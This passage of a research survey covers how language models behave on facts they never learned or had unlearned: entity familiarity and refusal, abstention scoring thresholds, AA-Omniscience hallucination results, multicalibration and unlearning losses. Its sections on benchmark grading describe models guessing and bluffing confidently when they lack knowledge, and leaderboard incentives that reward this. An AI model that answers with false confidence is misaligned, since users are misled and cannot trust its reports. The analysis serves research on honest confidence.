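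Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found related signals in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Some features responded to athletes, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it couldn't. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how often the chat model refused. The researchers had identified them using the base model, which suggests that chat finetuning used a distinction pretraining had already produced. This fits Kang's results, since a model can learn to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only if something inside it separates them from familiar ones.

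The signal responds to the name rather than the particular fact, so it can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model hadn't learned enough about his papers to answer.

The same problem could arise with the novelist. If the training data covered her two books but not her birthday, her name may be familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal. Unlearning only her birthday could leave a model in the same state. The month would be gone but her name would still be familiar, so the model might give a month more readily than it would for a stranger.

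### Models that never had the knowledge

Researchers can see what a model does without particular knowledge by training one from scratch on text that lacks it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in their pretraining text with labels such as PERSON184. A label stayed the same within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow a story without learning facts about anyone. For each of these models, they also trained an ordinary one with the same design on the same amount of text.

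When the models had to answer factual questions without any supporting text, the ordinary ones scored between 11 and 40 percent, and the ones without names between 0.4 and 3.9 percent. The suppression was strong although the software missed an estimated 10 to 13 percent of the names. It also depended on how many of the detected names the researchers replaced:

| Detected names replaced | Average accuracy without supporting text |
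|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Half | 20.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% |
| All | 2.9% |

The timing also mattered. When Cohen and colleagues continued an ordinary model's pretraining on text without names, its accuracy fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent. A model mostly retains the facts about people it has already learned, so late training on cleaned text is a poor substitute for leaving those facts out from the start.

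The models usually answered even when they lacked knowledge. When Cohen and colleagues gave them passages from a Wikipedia search, the models without names abstained on 17 to 20 percent of questions, compared with 10 to 13 percent for ordinary models, and scored higher. These rates measure how the models respond to imperfect evidence, not how often they would abstain with no evidence. Cohen and colleagues also finetuned every model on each kind of test, so by Kang's reasoning the finetuning answers probably shaped the guesses.

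The choice of what to remove affects the baseline too. Cohen and colleagues replaced the names of people, countries and nationalities, but kept dates. A model could still learn from their text that more people are born in one month than another, but it couldn't easily learn that the pattern differs between countries. Its natural baseline for the novelist would be the pattern for everyone whose birthday the text mentions, because it was taught about neither her nor her country.

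The models in *Deep Ignorance* lack a narrower body of knowledge, the hazardous biology that their developers filtered out. On a four-option test of the missing material, such a model might still score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. General biology could be enough to rule out some options. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question will average 33 percent by guessing among the rest, and one that can rule out two will average 50 percent. The wording may also reveal the answer, for instance if the correct option is usually the longest.

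Scores can also fall below 25 percent if the wrong options match common misconceptions that the model learned. A habit of choosing B or C raises or lowers the score only when the correct letters are unevenly distributed. Pure guessing on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a score of 30 percent.

A score above chance is therefore weak evidence that the filter missed something. A developer who lowers an unlearned model's score to exactly 25 percent may remove general biology that a filtered model would have kept.

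### Answers borrowed from another fact

A model can also fail to answer because later training interfered with a fact it once learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version of the experiment, the training data for each fact repeated the same statement in two formats. In another, it consisted of 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

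After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46 percent for the one trained on varied examples. A follow-up experiment showed that how well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. If they used varied examples for the later facts, the model still answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the original fact correctly, however it had learned that fact. If they used repeated statements, it answered 8 to 9 percent correctly.

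O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements had failed every question about a fact. Of its 327 wrong answers, 225 (69 percent) contained material from a fact it had learned later, so most were not abstentions. They describe this as the newest fact in their main text but count any later fact in their appendix. Either way, a question about Zorvathine could get a reply about something unrelated that the model had learned more recently.

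Learning a fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and in the typical case where the fact seemed lost, 69 percent of that increase remained. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still held the fact but couldn't access it, though they didn't show that it could be recovered. The training also lowered accuracy on a set of unrelated tasks from 81 to 62 percent, even with varied examples.

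These were invented facts in a small model, and most of them contradicted what it already believed, so the 69 percent may not hold for facts about real people. But the result suggests that a model recently finetuned on another writer's biography might also default to giving that writer's birth month as the novelist's. A user couldn't tell that answer from a real memory, and a test that checked only whether the model still answered "March" would count it as forgetting.

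## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A model that isn't sure of an answer can give it anyway or abstain. Which is better depends on how much a right answer would help and how much a wrong one would harm. Once a developer assigns points to both, those points determine how sure the model has to be before it answers.

### The threshold for answering

A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The developer chooses t, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

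p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only if this expression is positive. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer if p is above t and abstain if p is below it.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and with t = 0.75 it loses 3. A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points for answering under the first penalty, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the second. To choose t, a developer can compare the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If the harm is three times the benefit, t is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so the second of Kang and colleagues' reward rules (+2, 0 and −3) is the same scheme with t = 0.6.

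The choice of comparison group doesn't affect the decision about the novelist's birth month, because the probability of September is far below either threshold whether it is 8.3 or 10 percent. But suppose a user asks whether she went to university, and that 40 percent of people in her country did, compared with 80 percent of published novelists.

| Comparison group | Best answer | Chance of being right | Expected score, t = 0.5 | Expected score, t = 0.75 |
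|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in her country | No | 60% | 0.2 (answer) | −0.6 (abstain) |
| Published novelists | Yes | 80% | 0.6 (answer) | 0.2 (answer) |

At t = 0.75, whether the model should answer depends on the comparison group. At t = 0.5, the model should answer with either group, but the two groups lead to opposite answers. The scoring rule doesn't determine which group to use, because t measures only how bad a mistake is.

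A threshold of 0.5 also doesn't discourage blind guessing on yes-or-no questions. A coin flip is right half the time, so its expected score is 0, the same as abstaining.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't take off points for wrong answers, which amounts to setting t to 0. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a major reason hallucinations persist after finetuning. Nine of the ten widely used evaluations they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. Developers competing for leaderboard places therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

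Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests would help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the mainstream tests and stating the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A tester could then give a model the same questions at several thresholds. A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds t would answer fewer of them as t rises, and would not need a different strategy for each test.

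Wei Xing replied in *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* (2025) that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 percent of their questions. This prediction about customers could be true even if Kalai and colleagues are right about grading. A company worried about losing users can choose a lower threshold for answering, but its chatbot will then give more wrong answers.

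It is harder to tell how much of the guessing the grading causes. The argument about incentives shows which strategy is best for a test, but not that models guess because their developers trained or selected them for such tests. Kalai and colleagues themselves prove that pretraining already produces errors about arbitrary facts.

### Training for right answers and training for honest confidence

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, provide some indirect evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer, such as questions with no known answer, questions that rest on a false premise, and maths problems with a necessary number removed. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning training reduced abstention by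 24 percent on average, even in maths and science, the subjects it concentrates on. Carefully written instructions made models abstain more, but didn't solve the problem.

This is what we would expect if the training rewards only correct final answers, since abstaining then never earns a reward. But reasoning training also changes other things about a model, so this isn't proof. The questions also differ from the one about the novelist. A model can detect a missing number from the text of a maths problem, but to abstain on her birth month it has to detect a gap in its own memory.

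The calibration training that Damani and colleagues describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also rewards honest confidence. The reward is a point for a right answer minus the Brier score:

reward = o − (q − o)²

Here o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. A model that is right with probability p and states a confidence of p has an expected reward of p². To maximise the reward, it has to choose its most probable answer and state the correct confidence.

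The reward is closely related to the abstention threshold. Multiply the points for each threshold by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Then suppose that the model answers whenever q is above t, and average its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

∫₀^q (o − t) dt = qo − q²/2

This is half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so training with their reward prepares a model for every threshold. The developer can choose t afterwards, perhaps a high value for medical questions and a lower one for pub quizzes.

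Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, using questions that require facts from several passages. They removed some of those passages, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average, for example if a model is too sure about obscure writers and not sure enough about famous ones.

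### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does penalise wrong answers. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One question is which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models can't search the web, and they are told that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong.

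A second AI model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so it is the scheme above with t = 0.5. Under the grading instructions, a reply counts as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know but suggests some possibilities. So a model could reply "I don't know, but it might be September" about the novelist without risking a penalty.

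Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator counts every question the model failed to get fully right, so it differs between models. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and neither gives any partly right answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 |
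| "I don't know" | 15 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 15/30 = 50% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 15/85 = 18% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Index | 55 | 25 |

The models make the same number of errors, but A's hallucination rate is twice B's. This is the reference class problem again, because each model's rate is a frequency over the questions that model failed to answer correctly. If A learned the answers to all 15 questions it had declined, its rate would rise to 100 percent with no new errors. A user also has more reason to doubt an answer from B than one from A, even though B's rate is lower.

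The rate still measures how often a model bluffs when it can't give the right answer. But it doesn't distinguish facts the model never saw from facts it saw and failed to recall, so it doesn't directly measure what models do with things they were never taught.

When Artificial Analysis released the test in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got 39 percent of the questions right and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent. GPT-5 would have ranked higher under ordinary grading, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent. It answered about 49 percent of all the questions wrongly, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, even though all of them had been told that it was better to admit not knowing. This general instruction was evidently not enough, but it didn't include a numerical threshold of the kind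 Kalai and colleagues recommend.

These results also exposed a weakness of the index. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point out that no model came close to this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42 percent of the questions. They suggest that a future version could take off only half a point for a wrong answer. That would lower the threshold to one third and raise GPT-5's score to about 14, while a program that never answers would still score 0.

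### Results from late 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models score 2 points lower on it on average, so the new version doesn't explain the rise.

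Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It scores 54 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These rankings don't yet include the models that OpenAI released in November. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but isn't among the top three on the index.

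We can estimate from the published figures how many questions Carbon and Fable 5.1 got right and wrong, and what they would have scored with other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with t = 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher if t is below about 0.35, and Carbon scores higher if t is above that. This assumes that both models would give the same replies whatever the penalty, but their replies might change if their instructions stated it. Still, a developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is before judging which model handles missing knowledge better.

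Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted by including the test in its general ranking of AI models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of that ranking, and the share of failures that aren't wrong answers makes up another 5 percent. With this combination, a model can answer more questions correctly, make no new mistakes and still not raise its score. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, equal to 1 percent of the whole test. Its accuracy would rise from 68 to 69 percent, which would add 0.10 points to its general score. But its 22 wrong answers per hundred questions would then be out of 31 failures instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69 to 71 percent, which would subtract about 0.11 points. The AA-Omniscience Index doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is the same for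 every model.

A fall in the hallucination rate is easier to interpret when accuracy holds steady. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares a Thinking Machines model with its predecessor. The new model attempts 53 percent of the questions, down from 77 percent, but gets 34 percent right, up from 32 percent. Its hallucination rate is 27 percent, down from 61 percent. Wrong answers fell from about 41 to about 18 percent of all questions, so the drop in attempts came mostly from withholding answers that would have been wrong.

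Very small models can get a low hallucination rate just by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has only a billion parameters. In May 2026 it scored −1 on the original index, while others of about its size scored between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). It declined the vast majority of the questions, and its hallucination rate of 1 percent was for a time the lowest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Its index score and hallucination rate together imply that it got at most about 1 percent of the questions right.

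On the model's download page, a user asked how it could be beating the leading models, and whether it was almost the ideal tool for looking up knowledge. Someone who appears to be from OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a result by frequently refusing to answer, and recommended reading the result alongside accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

A slightly larger model in the same family, MiniCPM5-2B, shows why both are needed. In September it attempted 29 percent of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It got 8 percent of all the questions right and about 20 percent wrong, for an index of −12. Qwen3.5 9B got 16 percent right but scored −53 because it also answered about 69 percent wrong. MiniCPM5-2B is the safer of the two for someone who will act on whatever it says. However, most of the answers it gave were wrong, so at t = 0.5 it should have attempted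 even fewer questions.

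## Checking stated confidence group by group

A model's confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be badly wrong for some kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about writers and gives each answer a confidence of 30 percent. It gets 50 of the 100 questions about famous writers right, but only 10 of the 100 about obscure ones. It is well calibrated over the whole set, because 60 right answers out of 200 is 30 percent. But on questions about obscure writers, such as the novelist, its confidence is three times too high.

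Calibration is always measured over some set of questions, and a different set can give a different result. If 90 percent of the questions were about famous writers, the same model would be right 46 percent of the time. It would look underconfident, and a developer who responded by raising its confidence would make its answers about the novelist even more misleading.

Real models show such differences. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to be overconfident on tests of logical reasoning and of spotting hallucinations, but underconfident on science questions and an English exam. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studied more than 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the others. Calibration also varies with how many right answers a question has. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions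 with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions. Models did better on questions with more right answers, but their estimated confidence fell because the methods treated disagreement between right answers as doubt.

### Correcting many groups at once

One remedy is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2018 and called it multicalibration. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. For every confidence level p and every group g on a list, it requires that

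share of right answers among those in g with confidence p = p

Groups can overlap, so a single answer can belong to the groups for writers, women and people born before 1950. In practice, developers choose a small tolerance, α, and require the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group to be less than α divided by the group's share of all answers. Small groups get more leeway because they have fewer answers from which to measure accuracy.

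The correction needs a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong:

1. Round each confidence to the nearest step on a scale, such as tenths.
2. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, subtract the confidence from the share of right answers to get the gap.
3. Stop if every group is within the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, square each gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
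5. Find the combination with the largest result, add its gap to the confidence of every answer in it, and return to step 1.

In the example, the gap is 0.2 for famous writers and −0.2 for obscure ones. Two corrections move the confidence to 50 percent for famous writers and 10 percent for obscure ones, and the mean squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17. When groups overlap, correcting one can create a gap in another, so the algorithm has to keep checking. It eventually stops, because each correction lowers the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero.

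A developer who uses this method doesn't have to pick a single reference class for the novelist, but does have to list the groups. Calibration for obscure writers and for writers from her country doesn't guarantee calibration for obscure writers from her country, unless that group is also on the list. Finer groups also contain fewer marked answers. If a group has only five answers and one is right, the algorithm sets their confidence to 20 percent, whereas an insurer would give such a short record very little weight.

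### Results for language models

Detommaso and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested four models on six sets of questions. For the starting confidence, they asked a model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". On the MMLU exam, the algorithm above had a mean squared error of 0.252. Ordinary calibration, which rescales every confidence with one formula and ignores groups, had a lower error of 0.228. They then changed the algorithm to correct larger sets of answers at a time and to stop once the error on separate data no longer fell. This reduced its error to 0.225.

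They also reported squared errors for each of the exam's topics. The square roots of these give the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| Topic | No correction | Ordinary calibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 42 | 15 | 14 |
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the ordinary rescaling, and neither method helped much with religion. This may be because the groups didn't match the topics. Detommaso and colleagues formed them by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics.

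Groups made more difference in a newer experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, first corrected its confidence by topic. In computer security, answers with a confidence between 70 and 80 percent then looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, only 50.0 percent of its answers were right. The other 53 answers were 90.6 percent accurate. The percentages imply that the less accurate group had only about 34 answers, so its true accuracy could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Even so, the difference between the groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

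Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. They measured the mean squared error on answers they hadn't used for the correction:

| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall only | 0.137 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
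| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

PopQA is the closest of these to our problem, because Qwen3-8B got only 21 percent of its questions right. Giving every answer a confidence of 21 percent would have produced an error of about 0.166, less than half the 0.382 from the model's uncorrected confidence. PopQA is also the only one of the three where topics helped more than signs in the reasoning. When a model lacks most of the answers, how easy a type of question is to guess may matter more, and native languages are much easier to guess than birth months.

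In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their effort and ability as well as their confidence on 38 tasks. Effort ratings best predicted failure on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on tasks that required recall.

People chose all these groups based on what they thought might matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead search for groups automatically. Their method learns to place questions close together if the model makes similar errors in confidence on them, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. In a test with 10,000 artificial examples, they built in one region of overconfidence and one of underconfidence that nearly cancelled out overall. The estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. They also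 tested combinations of 12 language models and four benchmarks and found hidden regions in many of them, though some models were wrong in the same direction almost everywhere. The method has to penalise very small neighbourhoods because it could otherwise put every question in its own neighbourhood and treat chance errors as a pattern.

### When two models disagree

Two developers could correct their models for the same groups and still get very different predictions for many people. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. They accept that data can't determine a unique probability for one person, such as Alfred at the rodeo. But if two models give different predictions for many people, those people form a reference class themselves, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong.

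*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this into a procedure, which we can apply to whether the novelist went to university. Suppose two models agree about most people in her country but disagree about its published novelists. One gives each novelist a probability of 0.8, based on novelists worldwide, and the other gives 0.4, based on the country's whole population. Records show that half of the country's novelists went to university.

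1. The first model is too high by 0.3 and the second too low by 0.1, so the procedure starts with the first.
2. It lowers the first model's predictions for these novelists from 0.8 to 0.5.
3. The first model's mean squared error for them was (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.34. It is now 0.25, a fall of 0.09.
4. The models now say 0.5 and 0.4. If the developers want them to be closer than that, the procedure raises the second model's predictions by 0.1, which lowers its error by another 0.01.

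If novelists made up a tenth of all the cases, the first correction would reduce the first model's overall error by 0.009.

The procedure works for any two models that often disagree by more than some margin. It divides these disagreements into cases where the first model's prediction is higher and cases where the second's is. One of these sets must contain at least half of the disagreements. Within that set, the models' average predictions differ by more than the margin, so the observed rate must be at least half the margin away from one of them. Correcting that model lowers its error. Since errors can't fall below zero, repeating the procedure must eventually make these disagreements rare.

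The amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases and 800 rounds would bring two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases. This estimate is rough because it leaves out constant factors. With the constants included, Roth and colleagues prove an upper limit of 25,600 rounds for the same targets. The cases must also be ones that neither model has trained on.

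Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one in which God chose a random half of all days in advance and made rain certain on those. No one could tell these worlds apart from weather records. The procedure also doesn't correct mistakes that two models share. If both had given the novelists a probability of 0.8, the procedure would have kept that figure, although the true share was half.

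Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey. They reply that because such people are rare, an institution can send their cases to human experts or use whichever prediction favours them. That is reasonable advice for a hospital or an insurer. A language model could abstain in such cases if its developer can identify them.

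### What a group's accuracy says about one person

Multicalibration and reconciliation both improve predictions for groups, but the user wants to know about one person, the novelist. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration within groups can't close this gap. The paper is about risk scores, such as the estimated chance that someone will commit another crime. Writers on fairness often say that if scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score means the same thing whatever a person's race.

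Hu's example is Emily, a white woman of 20 with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80 percent risk. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, so the outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of 20-year-olds who score 8. But it occurs for only 67.5 percent of women with that score, and for 70 percent of white women aged 20 with that score. Calibration doesn't determine which figure applies to Emily. Calibrating by sex as well would remove this conflict, but Emily belongs to many other groups. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in all of them, because for any other predictor we can define a group that contains just the cases it got wrong.

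Hu applies the objection to Roth and colleagues too, arguing that more accurate predictions still don't give a score the same meaning for everyone. Hu and Roth and colleagues largely agree about the single case, since Roth and colleagues say they can't determine Kasey's true probability. The objection applies more strongly to a chatbot that displays "30%" next to an answer about the novelist, because users will naturally assume the figure describes that answer. A more accurate label would be "about 30% of our answers about little-known writers are right". This follows Hájek's advice to state what a probability is conditional on, and it lets a user who knows more about the novelist adjust the figure.

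In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which turns selected information about a case into a number, and an event has no probability of its own. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. We should therefore decide which sets matter and choose a method that we can expect to be calibrated on them.

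Höltgen says the sets that matter are those in which the stakes are the same. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, we should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. To know how well this policy will work, we need forecasts that are calibrated over the days when they are above 25 percent and over the days when they are below it. They don't need to be calibrated separately over other sets of days, such as Tuesdays.

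This also applies to a model that answers only above a confidence threshold, such as 75 percent when a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model gives 100 answers at 80 percent confidence, the developer expects 80 − 60 = 20 points. If only 70 of the answers are right, the score is 70 − 90 = −20, and the model should have abstained every time. The total score is the same whether the mistakes were about novelists or chemists.

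The choice of which answers to check together does matter to the novelists. Höltgen replaces the question of which class is correct with the question of which one we care about, which a developer can answer more easily. But different people care about different sets. A company may want calibration over all the answers it gives, while writers may want it for questions about writers. If a novelist cares only about answers about herself, there may be just one prediction to check, and a single yes-or-no prediction can be calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1 and turns out right. Höltgen accepts that we can't expect calibration when someone faces only a few decisions with very high stakes.

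### When nobody can check the answers

All these methods need outcomes, which are often missing for things a model was never taught. How much this matters depends on who has the information.

Sometimes the model lacks a fact about a person, but public records cover the group that person belongs to. Two developers might disagree about whether the model's baseline belief that a novelist was born in September should be 8.3 or 10 percent. Both baselines apply to everyone born in the novelist's country, so the developers can settle the disagreement with the country's birth records. A random sample of 5,000 births is enough, because its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points and the baselines are 1.7 points apart. Reconciliation works well here and doesn't require knowing when the novelist was born.

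In other cases, the only known outcomes are for people who differ from those the model will be asked about. Records of which novelists went to university probably cover mainly the better-known ones, who may be more likely to have gone. Detommaso and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds only for prompts like the ones used for the correction. Höltgen's reason for trusting past calibration has the same limit. If a method's average error over a large population is 20 percentage points, at most about 0.4 percent of samples of 500 would show an error below 5 points. A developer who gets a good result on 500 cases can be fairly confident about the population they came from, but learns little about novelists whom no reference work mentions.

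Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a stronger AI model could mark the answers when labels are missing. This could work for facts that the smaller model failed to learn, but not for facts that no model was taught. A better approach is to create unfamiliar questions on purpose. Before training, a developer could remove the birthdays of some randomly chosen writers from the training text and keep them for testing. This would fairly measure the model's confidence about facts it never saw, at least for writers whose birthdays somebody recorded.

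Some questions have no observed outcomes, such as what share of the country's unknown novelists keep a diary. If one model's estimate is 80 percent and another's is 40, there is no observed rate to correct them with, so Roth and Tolbert's argument doesn't apply. Höltgen suggests representing a disagreement between methods by an imprecise prediction, which here would be the range from 40 to 80 percent. The developer can report that range or have the model abstain, but shouldn't describe either estimate as calibrated.

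An overall check can easily miss people who ask for their data to be deleted, even when outcomes are available. If one question in 1,000 is about such a person, two models can agree on 99 percent of questions and still disagree on every question about these people. A developer can avoid missing them by listing them as a separate group. To check that group without keeping their data for long, the developer could grade the unlearned model's answers about many of them at once, save only the totals, and then delete the individual facts.

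## Choosing what an unlearned model should say

If the novelist asks a developer to remove her birthday from a model that answers "March", the developer has to decide what the model should learn to say instead. Most unlearning methods finetune the model to minimise a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss, weighted by λ, keeps the model's other answers as they were. The forget loss contains the target, if there is one.

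### Raising the error with no stopping point

Gradient ascent has no target. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to increase −ln P(March). This quantity is 0.05 when the model gives March a probability of 95 percent, 2.5 at one in twelve, and 13.8 at one in a million. Because it has no upper limit, training keeps pushing the probability of March down long after the model has lost the fact.

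Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tried this on Llama 3.2 3B. Their forget set covers 100 facts about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. They asked about each fact in many ways and counted it as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. By this standard the original model knew 76 percent of the facts. After gradient ascent it knew none, but it also failed every question on related topics, where it had averaged 60 percent. Adding a retain loss kept that average at 47 percent. But this model often repeated a single token, and its replies to general requests won only 22 percent of comparisons with the original model's, counting ties as half a win.

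Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the underlying difficulty the missing targets problem. The error on a forgotten example should rise only until it matches that of a model trained without the forget set, but nobody knows that value, and it differs from one example to the next. If 95 percent of people in the novelist's country share a native language, the model should stay about 95 percent sure of hers. Its probability for her birth month should fall to about 8 percent, and for her phone number to nearly zero. A developer who stops training at the right moment for one of these facts will stop too early or too late for the others. Raising the error on forgotten examples but not on retained ones can also be wrong, because a model retrained without the forget set may find some forgotten examples as easy as before and similar retained examples harder.

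Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows the process down. Its forget loss compares P, the probability of the old answer, with P₀, the probability that the original model gave it:

NPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

β is a positive constant. As P falls, the loss approaches zero and the push on the model weakens. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO damages models because its loss, like that of gradient ascent, has no limit. This can't be right, since Singh and colleagues point out that the loss never goes below zero. But it does have its minimum in the wrong place, because it rewards every reduction in March's probability, including those below one in twelve. In their test, NPO left 6 percent of the facts in place, and the model won 27 percent of comparisons.

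Georgiev and colleagues instead predict what a retrained model would output, and train towards the prediction:

1. Train many models on random parts of the data. Use them to estimate b_i(x), the amount that training example i adds to the output for input x.
2. Subtract the contributions of the forget set: target(x) = current output(x) − Σ b_i(x), summed over the forget set.
3. Finetune the model to match these targets on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set.

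The researchers first tested the last step, finetuning, with outputs from models they had actually retrained. The finetuned model closely matched these outputs, and finetuning used less than 5 percent of the computation of full retraining. Finetuning on predicted outputs worked nearly as well, whereas older methods often left the model less like a retrained one than it was before.

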